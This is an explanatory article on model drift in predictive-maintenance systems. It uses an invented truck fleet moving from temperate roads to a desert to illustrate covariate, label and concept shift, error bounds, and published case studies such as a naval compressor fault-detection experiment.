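# Model drift when a predictive-maintenance system moves from temperate to desert conditions

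## A maintenance model and the fleet it was trained on

Predictive maintenance uses sensor and repair records to forecast failures, so that mechanics can service parts before they break. Trucking firms, railways and airlines all use it, and many operators now make the forecasts with a machine-learning model. The model is a program that learns which patterns tend to come before a failure from past readings and recorded outcomes, known as its training data. Those patterns hold for the conditions in which the records were collected. If the vehicles move to a climate or a kind of work that the records do not cover, the forecasts can get worse even though the model has not changed. Engineers call this model drift. The arithmetic below uses an invented fleet of 1,000 trucks that moves from temperate roads to a desert.

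Older vehicle maintenance policies need no forecast. An operator can run a part until it fails and then repair it (reactive maintenance), or replace it at fixed intervals (preventive maintenance). *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit of the US armed forces by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares the policies using a tyre as an example. A tyre that fails at speed may damage the suspension and injure someone, and if this happens somewhere remote, the operator must send parts and people there. Replacing tyres every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever their condition, avoids most of this harm but discards tyres that are still usable. Under predictive maintenance, the operator uses sensor data and past records to decide when to replace the tyre. Predictive maintenance does not always require AI, as GAO points out, and an operator can use all three policies on different parts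 of the same vehicle.

### From sensor to workshop

The truck maker Scania has released data that make the steps easy to follow. *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes records from 33,641 trucks for a single engine component, which the company does not name.

Readings from onboard sensors accumulate in the truck's control units until Scania collects them, remotely or by cable at a workshop. A software update can reset the counters to zero, so someone has to clean the series afterwards. Engineers then turn the readings into features, the numbers that the model receives. Scania's experts picked 14 variables. Eight are running counters and six are histograms, which record how much of a quantity fell into each of several ranges. Kharazian and colleagues give the example of distance driven, split by outside temperature into four bins: below −20 degrees,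 −20 to 0, 0 to 20, and above 20. The choice of bins matters because, with these, a kilometre driven at 25 degrees and one driven at 45 add to the same count.

The model also needs labels, the recorded outcomes that it is meant to predict. Scania takes them from invoices and work orders. A component counts as failed if a workshop changed it or marked it as repaired, and otherwise as healthy, so a part that a cautious mechanic replaced early also counts as failed. The company sees only the work of its own official workshops, so it kept only trucks with a complete service history. Other projects have no failure records. *Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults* (Kuiper, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses US Army vehicle data, with fault codes from the onboard computer as labels. The model in that paper therefore forecasts fault codes, and its value for forecasting breakdowns depends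 on how closely the two are correlated. For the example fleet, the label is whether a truck failed within 30 days of the reading.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model is a formula, often a very large one, that calculates a truck's risk of failure from its features. To decide which trucks to flag, the operator sets an alarm threshold. Trucks above it go on a list, and a mechanic decides whether to inspect, replace the part or send the truck back out.

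The best alarm threshold depends mostly on money. Scania's experts priced a needless workshop check at 7 to 10 units and a missed or badly late alarm at 200 to 500. If a truck is either healthy or about to fail, flagging it wrongly costs 10 and ignoring it wrongly costs 500. Flagging is therefore cheaper once the risk of failure passes 10/510, or about 2%, so an operator with costs like these should accept many false alarms.

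The chain above describes a failure classifier, which sorts vehicles into those likely and those unlikely to fail within a set time. The same readings can also be used for anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal readings look like and flags departures from them, without naming a cause or needing labelled failures. *Feasibility of Diagnostics, Prognostics and Hybrid Prognostics across Multiple Platforms* (Thurston, McConky and colleagues, 2019) calls this the first layer of capability, because it may require little initial knowledge of the particular machine. In its tests on US Army trucks, the detectors worked for a fault in the transmission control assembly but were not sensitive enough to find failing fuel injectors.

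Estimating remaining useful life is more ambitious, since the output is the time left before the part needs attention. *Continual learning for predictive maintenance* (Hurtado, Salvati and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from diagnosis, which finds a fault that is already there. A good estimate would let a workshop plan weeks ahead, but it is hard to get. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) tried a coarse version of the task, training models on the Scania data to place each truck in one of five windows before failure. The selected model correctly placed one of the 82 test trucks that belonged in the three middle windows, and 51 of the 60 that were about to fail.

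### The example fleet in temperate use

The example fleet has 1,000 trucks, and all its figures are invented. Over 30 days on temperate roads, 20 trucks fail, which gives a base rate of 2%. The model flags 16 of those 20 trucks before they fail and misses 4, so its sensitivity, the share of coming failures that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy trucks that it leaves unflagged, is 95%, so it raises false alarms on 49 of the 980 healthy trucks.

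| Example fleet, temperate, 30 days (invented) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Healthy | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged trucks that would have failed: 16 of 65, or 24.6%. That looks poor for a model with 95% specificity, and the reason is simply that healthy trucks outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1. With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c,

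precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)(1 − c)) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049) = 0.246.

About three in four flags are wrong, but the list is still useful because a flagged truck has about twelve times the average risk, while an unflagged truck has a risk of about 0.4%. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure here because the model classifies 947 trucks correctly, fewer than the 980 that a useless model would get right by never flagging any.

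Real figures can look much worse. If any forecast of failure within the four nearer windows counts as a flag, the model that Dimidov and colleagues selected flagged 128 of the 142 test trucks that were approaching failure, a sensitivity of 90%. It also flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 healthy trucks, so its precision was about 3.9%. Using the model is still sensible under Scania's cost scheme, because its errors cost 37,733 units, against 49,671 for treating every truck as about to fail and 56,100 for flagging none. But Dimidov and colleagues concede that so many false alarms bring the policy closer to preventive maintenance. Scania also altered the repair rates before publishing the data, so the counts indicate how the model behaves but not how often Scania's trucks break down.

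### What a test on the same fleet measures

A model can score well on trucks from its own training data largely by memorizing them, so its builders test it on records they kept out of training. Kharazian and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the trucks to training, 15% to validation (for choosing between versions of the model) and 15% to the final test. Random assignment also makes the test trucks resemble the training trucks. Kharazian and colleagues found nearly identical proportions of engine types, wheel layouts and other specifications across the three groups.

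So a good score is evidence about other trucks from that fleet, doing the same work under the same conditions. P(x, y) describes how often readings x and outcomes y occur together in the temperate fleet. The training and test records both come from P, so the test set's error rate estimates the error rate under P. Trucks in the desert generate records from a different distribution, Q, which the test does not sample. Testing ten times as many temperate trucks would give a more precise estimate of the error rate under P but leave the error rate under Q just as uncertain. The model may work well in the desert, but the test gives no evidence that it will.

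Sometimes training and test data are closer still. Kuiper and colleagues forecast whether a vehicle would show a fault in the next 30 minutes and reached an AUC of 0.950. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random case with a fault above a random case without one; guessing gives 0.5.) The AUC rose to 0.978 when they added information that, in the test, came from sensor readings taken during the half-hour being forecast. They allowed the same vehicles in the training and test sets, reasoning that in practice the model would keep updating as each vehicle runs. The test is fair for that use, but it gives a fleet manager little idea of how the model would do on a vehicle it has no history for, let alone one in another climate. Writing for the US standards institute NIST, mainly about generative AI, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say more generally in *Challenges to the Monitoring of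 Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release mostly happen in controlled settings, which cannot account for real-world conditions.

The obvious remedy is to add desert records to the training data, but often there are none. *The Defence AI Playbook* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) describes a project to forecast which spare parts British Army vehicles will need. Some of the vehicles date back to the 1980s and lack modern digital monitoring, so the model would have to learn from a decade of manually kept failure and usage records, whose accuracy and consistency are doubtful. Better record-keeping would fix the inaccuracies, but the ministry would still lack data from future deployments, as it says, "by definition". An army may hold records from an earlier tour in a similar place, and these would help, though the vehicles, loads and roads may have differed. The same case study proposes to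 start with a handful of parts on one type of vehicle and expand to the whole fleet. That may work, but each new type of vehicle is also outside the training data and needs its own test.

### What drifts

Distribution shift is any difference between training and operation in how often particular readings and outcomes occur, alone or together (Q ≠ P). The mix of readings may change, failures may become more or less common, or the same readings may carry a different risk of failure.

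Data drift is a measured change in a model's input data. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) defines it similarly, as a change in the statistical properties of the inputs compared with training. Data drift can be harmless. If the trucks start working nights, headlamp hours will rise, but a model that gives them no weight will forecast engine failures as well as before. Model drift is a fall in a deployed model's performance caused by distribution shift. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) separates the two terms because a shift in the data need not degrade the model much.

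The terminology for drift is not settled. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) lists several names for the same change in inputs, including covariate shift, data drift and a type of "concept drift". A manager who reads "no drift detected" in a supplier's document should therefore ask whether the supplier checked for changes in the inputs or counted the model's errors.

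The word "drift" is misleading in one respect, because the model itself doesn't change when it moves from temperate roads to the desert. Its parameters stay the same, and the same readings produce the same risk. Only the conditions have changed, so the model's predictions match them less well.

"Drift" also suggests slow change, which is the subject of much of the research. *Drift Happens* (2026) examines models that stay in service for months, years or decades while the data change. In a truck fleet, this would mean ageing engines, newer vehicles and altered routes. Dimidov and colleagues prescribe periodic retraining to account for changes in fleet composition and usage, and this may well be enough if each month's records resemble the last.

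*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of environment, over time or space, and biased selection of the training sample as separate causes of distribution shift. The desert case fits either description, since one can say that the trucks moved or that the training records came from too few places. Hurtado and colleagues distinguish abrupt from gradual change, and permanent change from transient change that later reverses, sometimes in a cycle like the seasons. They give a machine placed in a different environment as an example of permanent change. The example fleet's move is abrupt and lasts as long as the deployment does. On the first day in the desert, the operator has no local outcomes for retraining the model. Because each label covers 30 days, the first complete set arrives a month later, and until then mechanics work from the temperate model's list.

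## How a move to the desert makes the predictions wrong

Desert use affects the trucks, their sensors and the work that crews do on them. Some of these effects change only the readings. Others make failures more common, or raise the risk for trucks whose readings look ordinary. This last case is the hardest for a failure model because nothing in its input has changed.

### What the desert does to a truck

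Dust is the main problem. *Desert Operations*, a field manual shared by the U.S. Army and Marine Corps, calls dust and sand "probably the greatest danger" to working equipment in the desert. *Problems with Intake Air Filtration in Piston and Turbine Combustion Engines* (2026), a review from the Military University of Technology in Warsaw, reports dust concentrations of 0.0004 to 0.1 grams per cubic metre on highways and 0.03 to 8 grams around a convoy of wheeled vehicles driving over sand. The ranges overlap, so some temperate trucks already work in dustier air than some desert trucks, but the worst sandy conditions are 80 times as dusty as the worst highway. Dziubak and Szwedkowicz calculate that a vehicle on dirt roads, at 0.1 grams per cubic metre, draws about 960 grams of dust into its air cleaner in eight hours. With the same airflow, the cleanest highway air would bring in about 4 grams.

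The air filter clogs first. As it fills, the engine gets less air, loses power and burns more fuel. How long this takes varies a lot even in ordinary use. Novitskiy, Melnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Management of Reliability and Techno-Economic Efficiency of Vehicles*, studied 25 filters from Mazda cars and 25 from Renaults in city and mixed driving, and found that they lasted between about 6,000 and 17,000 km. They attribute much of the spread to operating conditions. (The paper's coefficients of variation do not match its own means and standard deviations, so the plain range is the safer figure.)

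Some dust gets through the filter and wears the engine. According to *Problems with Intake Air Filtration in Piston and Turbine Combustion Engines*, a truck's filter should stop 99.5% to 99.9% of particles larger than 2 to 5 micrometres. If those rates held for all the dust, 1 to 5 of the 960 grams would still enter the engine each day. Most of the dust is silica, which is harder than the usual engine materials. Grains of 7 to 18 micrometres wear the piston and cylinder fastest, while larger grains are at first too big to fit between the surfaces. Worn piston rings let hot gas leak into the oil, heating and thinning it. Grain size also differs between deserts. Particles under 20 micrometres make up about 82% of the dust mass near Tashkent but 28.5% in the Libyan desert, so failure records from one desert may be a poor guide to another.

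Oil carries the grit around the engine. A document on GulfLINK (1996), a US military website about the Gulf War, compares sandy lubricant to valve-grinding compound and warns that it may wear parts faster than running them with no lubricant. The US Army advises changing oil about twice as often in the desert as in the United States or Europe, partly because of grit and partly because unburnt fuel seeps down the cylinder walls and dilutes the oil.

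Heat also causes faults. Engines tend to run above their best temperature, which wears them and makes oil seals leak. Because the cooling and lubrication systems depend on each other, a fault in one soon strains the other. Local water can leave mineral scale in the radiator. Batteries hold their charge poorly, and rubber seals turn brittle. Sand can reach 165°F (74°C), which weakens tyres against sharp rocks, and a tyre inflated to the correct pressure on a cold night may burst the next afternoon. Rough ground is hard on suspensions and transmissions, especially in wheeled vehicles. The mix of problems varies between deserts, and humidity, which hardly matters in most of them, does matter around the Persian Gulf. All of this comes from a U.S. Army manual.

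Desert conditions also affect the sensors. An air-flow meter measures flow by the current needed to keep an element hot as passing air cools it, and dust insulates that element. In bench tests in *Problems with Intake Air Filtration in Piston and Turbine Combustion Engines*, a coating of test dust lowered the meter's output voltage by about 12% across its working range. The engine computer treats the lower voltage as less air and injects less fuel, so the engine loses power even though only the sensor is faulty. Day and night temperatures can differ by 70°F (40°C), and *TM 9-2320-360-10*, the operator's manual for an Army heavy tractor, advises that precision instruments may need more frequent adjustment as a result. Blown sand also damages wiring and gets into connectors, which may leave gaps in the data.

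Crews respond by servicing the trucks more often. *TM 9-2320-386-10*, another Army vehicle manual, calls for frequent attention to the air cleaner, cooling system and lubrication points in dusty areas, and the U.S. Army wants air cleaners checked at least daily. The extra servicing prevents failures but also changes the data. If a crew cleans the filter every morning, the intake pressure can look normal on a truck that has taken in far more dust than any truck in the training data.

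### Covariate, label and concept shift

As before, P is the temperate distribution of readings x and outcomes y, and Q is the desert one. A truck that fails within 30 days has y = 1, and a healthy one has y = 0. P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the readings, which is what a failure model tries to estimate. There are two ways to split the joint distribution into parts:

P(x, y) = P(x)·P(y|x) = P(y)·P(x|y).

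The three kinds of shift differ in which part changes:

- Covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y|x) = P(y|x). The trucks produce a different mix of readings, while a truck with given readings is as likely to fail as before.
- Label shift: Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x|y) = P(x|y). Failures become more or less common, while failing trucks show the same symptoms as before and healthy trucks look as healthy as before.
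- Concept shift: Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x). The same readings carry a different risk.

The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes label shift as the case where "only p(y) changes", which is common shorthand but can mislead. If failures become more common and their symptoms stay the same, Bayes' rule implies that the risk for any given reading also rises. The odds of failure increase by the same factor for every truck. If the base rate goes from 2% to 8%, that factor is (0.08/0.92) / (0.02/0.98), or about 4.3, and a truck with a predicted risk of 10% has a real risk of 32%. Because the trucks stay in the same order of risk, label shift is the easiest kind of concept shift to correct, which is why it has its own name.

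Most of the physical effects fit one kind of shift better than the others, though often with a condition attached.

| Desert effect | What happens in the data | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hot air raises intake and coolant temperatures | High readings become common | Covariate, if a given temperature is no more dangerous than before |
| Rough ground breaks more suspension parts | More failures, with the usual symptoms beforehand | Label, if healthy trucks still give their old readings |
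| Heat shortens battery life | More failures, and different voltages on healthy trucks too | Label and covariate |
| Dust wears the engine, and no sensor measures dust | Ordinary readings, higher risk | Concept |
| Dust coats the air-flow meter | Healthy engines record low airflow | Concept, because a recorded value no longer means what it did |
| Crews change the oil twice as often | Long intervals between changes disappear, and oil of a given age is dirtier | Covariate and concept |
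| Crews replace worn parts early | Fewer breakdowns for the same readings | Concept |

Pure label shift is probably rare here. It requires healthy trucks to look the same in the data as they did at home, and heat alone makes that unlikely. Calculating its effect is still useful because it shows what a higher failure rate does on its own.

Whether the move counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on what the model receives as input. Suppose a part fails more often at 45 degrees than at 25. The move would then be covariate shift for a model that receives the actual temperature, but concept shift for one that receives Scania's bins, which put both temperatures together.

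Hurtado and colleagues classify drift differently. They use "prior probability drift" for a change in P(y), and their example is a change in the definition of a fault. By the definitions above, that is also concept shift, since trucks with unchanged readings would get different labels. Such a change could easily happen on deployment. If a workshop starts replacing parts as a precaution and the operator counts every replacement as a failure, as in Scania's labels, the recorded failure rate will rise even if no more trucks break down.

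### When unfamiliar readings do harm

Under covariate shift, a model's estimates remain correct if the risk for given readings stays the same and the model has learned that risk correctly over the whole desert range. It will flag more trucks if more trucks have dangerous readings, which is what the operator wants. The error rate may still rise, because the desert may produce more trucks with intermediate risks, such as 40%, which are hard to classify. No other model using the same readings could avoid those errors.

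The move causes harm when the model's estimates are poor in the range where the desert trucks run. One cause is sparse training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that only 12 trucks in the temperate records had a coolant temperature above 100°C and one of them failed. The observed failure rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%. An error in this estimate would barely change the temperate test score, because so few trucks run that hot, but it could affect half the fleet in the desert.

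The other cause is that the model's form is wrong outside the range it was fitted to. Say the risk is 1% when the coolant is at 80°C and 2% at 90°C, and the training data stop there (again, the numbers are invented). A straight line through those points gives 3.5% at 105°C. A decision tree, which sorts readings into ranges and gives each range one value, would put 105°C in its top range and return about 2%. If the true risk climbs steeply and reaches 10% at 105°C, both predictions are far too low, although both models fitted the temperate data well.

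A published air-filter model shows how a move to the desert could easily make predictions wrong. *Machine Learning-Based Predictive Maintenance for Car Air Filters* (Johari, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) uses 32,167 samples from a single 2014 Suzuki Grand Vitara. The inputs include airflow, intake pressure and intake air temperature, all of which desert use can alter. The best model, which reached an F1 score of 0.983 on validation data (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect), was a nearest-neighbour model. It classifies a new reading by a vote among the most similar training readings. If the air is at 45°C and every training sample comes from a cooler day, the model still classifies the reading, with no warning that even the most similar training readings are very different from it.

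Two details of the method make the high score harder to rely on elsewhere. All the worn-filter samples were collected before the mechanic changed the filter and all the good-filter samples afterwards, so the model could have used any difference in weather between the two periods to tell them apart. Johari and colleagues also discarded values outside set limits as noise. This is a normal way to clean data, but an operator who kept the temperate limits in the desert might discard the readings that show what has changed.

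Another problem arises when the desert produces readings that never occur in temperate conditions. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) defines covariate shift to require overlap, meaning that any reading that occurs in the new setting must also be possible in the old one. Without overlap, one cannot check whether the risk at such a reading has stayed the same, because there are no temperate trucks to compare. If no temperate truck ever ran at 115°C, for example, the temperate records cannot show how dangerous that temperature is, so the model's risk estimate there is a guess. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined without overlap, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from samples.

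### Dust that no sensor records

Concept shift usually happens because something that affects the risk is missing from the data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) says that concept shift is common in tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as truck records) because of missing variables and hidden confounders. Dust is a good candidate for such a missing variable, because the inputs that Johari and colleagues list do not include it and a clean filter removes most of the indirect evidence.

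Take a group of trucks with identical readings. In this invented example, their risk of failure is 3% if they work in low dust and 15% if they work in high dust. The model has no dust measurement, so the best it can learn is the average for the group:

P(y = 1|x) = P(low dust|x) × 3% + P(high dust|x) × 15%.

On temperate roads, 5% of these trucks work in high dust, so their average risk is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 15% = 3.6%. In the desert, 80% do, so the average risk rises to 0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 15% = 12.6%. The readings and the effect of dust on an engine are unchanged, so the model still predicts 3.6%, although the risk is now 3.5 times as high.

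The alarm threshold determines whether this leads to a wrong decision. An operator who flags every truck above 2% would flag these trucks in both places. An operator with a 5% threshold would flag none of them, and in the desert about one in eight would fail. Comparing temperate and desert readings would not reveal the problem for this group, because the readings do not differ.

A dust sensor would turn the problem into covariate shift, in which the risk for a given reading and dust level is the same in both places and only the share of trucks working in high dust changes. This helps only if the model has learned the high-dust risk properly. Among 1,000 temperate trucks with these readings, about 50 would have worked in high dust and 7 or 8 of those would have failed, which is very little to learn from, particularly if the model has dozens of other inputs. If the operator fits the sensor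 only on arrival, the temperate records contain no dust values, so the model cannot learn the effect of dust from them.

### The Route Fifty example

Route Fifty's *Fixing ‘concept drift’*, a 2021 article for people who work on government technology, describes a move from temperate to desert terrain as a case where concept drift "might have occurred". The article mentions predictive maintenance elsewhere, but this example is about an autonomous vehicle and its camera.

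The article defines concept drift as predictions becoming inaccurate "for similar input data". A desert road does not look much like a temperate one, so the example seems to be mainly covariate shift. The correct labels mostly stay the same, since a boulder should be labelled a boulder in either place. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* makes this point about computer vision in general, where people would give an image the same label wherever it came from. An exception could arise if the vehicle has to judge which ground it can drive on. A smooth brown surface may be firm earth at home and soft sand in the desert, and that would be concept drift.

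The article contrasts the desert with a dirty camera lens, which it classes as data drift and not concept drift. That is right if the dirt produces smudged images unlike anything in the training data. But if the dirt hides a pedestrian, the camera records what looks like an empty road, and the same image now goes with a different outcome. The dusty air-flow meter is a similar case. The type of shift therefore depends on whether the same recorded input still goes with the same outcomes, which can't be determined from the place or the cause alone.

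Route Fifty's warning about overconfidence is sounder. It gives the example of a model that is right 70 times out of 100 but has a confidence score of 99%. A model's confidence scores, like its predictions, are based on the old data, so a high score in the desert is no evidence that the model still works there.

### The example fleet in the desert

Suppose first that the desert raises the example fleet's base rate from 2% to 8% and changes nothing else, which is pure label shift. Failing trucks and healthy trucks each produce the same readings as before, so sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 95%. The model catches 64 of the 80 trucks that fail and misses 16. It also raises false alarms on 46 of the 920 healthy trucks, or 5%.

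Detection could also get worse, because engines worn by dust may fail without the symptoms that the model learned in temperate conditions, and healthy engines that run hot may resemble the temperate trucks that were about to fail. If sensitivity fell to 50% and specificity to 80%, the model would catch 40 failing trucks, miss 40 and raise 184 false alarms. These two percentages are assumptions for illustration, and a real fleet could do better or worse.

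| Example fleet, 30 days (all figures invented) | Temperate | Desert, higher base rate only | Desert, worse detection too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks that would fail | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Caught | 16 | 64 | 40 |
| Missed | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| False alarms | 49 | 46 | 184 |
| Total flagged | 65 | 110 | 224 |
| Precision | 24.6% | 58.2% | 17.9% |
| Risk of an unflagged truck | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.2% |

In the middle column, precision more than doubles, to 64/110, but four times as many trucks break down without warning. Both figures rise because more trucks are failing. The model is no better or worse at telling failing trucks from healthy ones. A manager who watched only precision would conclude that the model had improved, and mechanics would probably agree, since more than half of their inspections would now find a real fault.

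Precision is not a much better guide to the last column. It falls from 24.6% to 17.9%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation, while missed failures rise from 4 to 40. The risk of failure among unflagged trucks rises from 0.4% in temperate conditions to 5.2% in the desert. That may matter more than the extra false alarms, because crews assume an unflagged truck is safe and may send it far from a workshop.

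The model's errors also cost more in the desert. The figures here assume that a false alarm costs 10 units and a missed failure 500, both within the ranges Scania's experts gave. At home, the model's errors cost 2,490 units and inspecting every truck would cost 9,800, so the model saves 7,310. If only the base rate changes in the desert, the errors cost 8,460 and inspecting every truck would cost 9,200, so the saving falls to 740. If detection also worsens, the errors cost 21,840, and the operator would do better to ignore the model and inspect every truck, if the workshop had the capacity. Lowering the alarm threshold might recover some of the loss, but how much depends on how well the model still ranks the trucks.

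### A mathematical limit on the desert error

The fleet calculation assumes values for sensitivity and specificity. Ideally, one would calculate the drop in performance before the move, using the temperate test score and some measure of how different the desert is. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) comes close to this by proving upper limits on a model's error in a new setting.

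Write ε_P(h) for the error rate of a model h under temperate conditions and ε_Q(h) for its error rate in the desert. Their first result is

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + d₁(P, Q) + D.

The term d₁ measures how far the distribution of readings has moved. It is twice the largest difference between the temperate and desert probabilities of any set of readings. D is the average difference between the true temperate and desert risks at the same readings, taken over whichever fleet's trucks give the smaller average. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) presents a related bound and labels the corresponding terms "covariate shift" and "posterior drift" (another name for concept shift).

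In the dust example, d₁ is zero for trucks with identical readings, and D is 12.6% − 3.6% = 9%. A model that flags none of these trucks is wrong 3.6% of the time at home, so the limit on its desert error is 3.6% + 9% = 12.6%, which matches the true figure. But calculating D requires the desert risk, which the operator does not know. Ben-David and colleagues expect D to be small in practice. That seems reasonable for many language tasks, where people in different settings mostly agree on the right answer, but much less so for trucks with an unmeasured cause of failure.

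Their second result, the one that researchers usually cite, replaces d₁ with a quantity that one can estimate from unlabelled readings:

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ.

Here h belongs to some class of models, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of temperate trucks and some fraction of desert trucks. The term d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of models. It ranges from zero, when every pair disagrees equally often in both places, to 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of temperate and desert error that any single model in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the class works well in both places, and training on temperate data cannot be expected to produce a good desert model.

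To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The desert error of h is at most the desert error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the desert. That rate can exceed their temperate disagreement rate by at most ½·d. In temperate conditions, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their temperate errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

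Estimating d from m unlabelled readings from each place adds 4·√[(2v·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] to the bound, which then holds with probability 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model class is. For a simple linear rule with nine inputs, v is 10. With 1,000 readings from each place and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 1.6. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing, whatever the trucks' readings are. Bringing the term down to 0.05 takes about two million independent readings from each place.

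More data would not make the bound useful in the desert case, because the bound has to cover every model in the class, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose the class contains one rule that never flags a truck and another that flags every truck with intake air above 35°C. The two rules almost never disagree on temperate roads, but in a hot desert they may disagree on nearly every truck. If they do, ½·d is close to 1 and the limit on the desert error is above 100%, which no model could exceed. Yet the model in use may give temperature no weight and work as well as it did before the move.

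A small λ is not very reassuring either, because the bound counts a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. When failures are rare, missing them adds little to the total error, even though they are most of what the operator cares about. In the example fleet, the rule that never flags a truck misses every failure, yet its error rate is only 2% at home and 8% in the desert, so λ is at most 10% for any class that includes it. Estimating λ would also require outcome data from the desert.

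The bound does confirm that a good temperate score is not enough, since the other two terms do not depend on it. A newer guarantee written specifically for maintenance has the same limitation. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, show how the gap between training error and true error narrows as the number of run-to-failure histories grows, but they assume that all the machines come from one fleet distribution, which is not true when a model trained on temperate trucks is used on desert trucks. To find out how much accuracy a model loses, someone has to run machines in conditions missing from the training data and count the errors, as researchers have done with a naval compressor.

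## Measured losses when machines run in conditions missing from the training data

US Navy ships use compressed air to start engines and operate valves, and a ship may spend the winter in the Arctic and the following summer near the equator. Dingley, Eklund and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fault-detection model trained on a compressor in one season still works in another (*Impact of Environmental Temperature Variation on Vibration-Based Fault Detection for Air Compressors*). The experiment is small, but the example fleet faces a similar problem.

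### A naval compressor in winter and summer

The team ran a compressor in a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia during one period in winter and one in summer. They recorded it switched off, running normally, and with each of six faults that the engineers introduced on purpose. The faults were two kinds of air leak, a worn piston, a partly covered air inlet, a partly blocked inlet for the cooling seawater, and both blockages at once. The compressor ran normally for 20 to 30 minutes before each fault was introduced, then ran with the fault for about 10 minutes. Three accelerometers, mounted at right angles to one another, sampled the vibration 10,000 times a second.

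The team calculated the power spectral density of these signals, which is the vibration power at each frequency. Damage changes how the power is spread across frequencies, and a classifier can learn the pattern. The classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The team trained one forest on the winter data and tested it on the summer data, then did the reverse with another.

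Both forests did poorly. The frequencies that best separated faulty from normal running in winter differed distinctly from the best ones in summer, and even a healthy compressor had a different spectrum in the two seasons. Dingley and colleagues attribute this to temperature, since cold air is denser and loads the machine differently, while warmth thins the oil and expands the parts.

The size of the loss is hard to determine. The paper presents its results as confusion matrices, which count each true condition against each predicted one, and gives no accuracy figures in its text. It also has no matrix for a winter model tested on winter data, so readers cannot tell how many of the errors came from the change of season and how many the model would have made anyway.

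A third forest, trained on both seasons, did much better than the other two, which suggests that the vibration data contain enough information to identify most of the faults in either season. But Dingley and colleagues do not say whether they tested this forest on records left out of its training, and they refer readers to a companion paper for details of model development. If they tested it on its own training data, memorization could explain much of the improvement. Even a random split between training and test data would be a lenient test, because one second of a steady ten-minute run looks much like the next.

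All three forests failed to detect the partly covered air inlet. This is the most worrying result for a truck operator, because a dust-clogged filter also restricts airflow. Even the forest trained on both seasons missed the fault, so the change of season can't be the whole explanation, and records from more climates might not help. Dingley and colleagues suggest that the accelerometers may have been badly placed, or that the restriction was too slight to change the vibration.

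To create the cooling fault, the engineers meant to cut the seawater flow by 50%, but they later found that they had cut it by only about 15%. The models mostly classified the result as normal running, which may be nearly right, so these classifications should carry little weight in judging the models.

The experiment was also limited to one compressor, one winter period and one summer period. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as compressor wear or how a sensor was attached, would look like an effect of temperature. The team plans to vary temperature, humidity and workload deliberately in later tests, which should separate these causes.

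An April 2026 article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the compressor project as exploratory. Dingley says in the article that, on sample data, the models use 10 indicators that "reliably flag common faults, such as leaks and restrictions". That is hard to reconcile with three models missing a restricted inlet, unless the team has since changed the models or the faults. Dingley adds that the team has yet to find out whether the results hold in real-world conditions.

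### Five cars and one very large error

In *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles*, Khemani and Qureshi (2026) tested a model that estimates the number of days until a car needs a service. The test used records of 992 trips by five real cars in India, Germany and Brazil. They trained the model on simulated vehicles, then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on each car's own trips. For 11 services, they compared the model's estimates over the preceding 30 days with the actual time left.

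The mean error was 49.7 days. Most of this came from one car, a Toyota Etios in Recife, Brazil, which had an error of about 206 days for each of two services. On the last drives before those services, the model predicted that they were still 276 and 312 days away. The mean error for the other nine services was 15.1 days.

Khemani and Qureshi blame a shift in geography and time. Recife has a tropical coastal climate, while the simulated training data and the other cars represent Indian and European conditions. The age of the data is a poor explanation. They write that the Etios data are three to five years older than the data from the other four cars, but their own summary of the fleet dates the Etios trips to 2020 and those of a Seat León in Germany to 2017 and 2018. Despite the León's older data, the model's errors for its two services were only 9.7 and 23.1 days.

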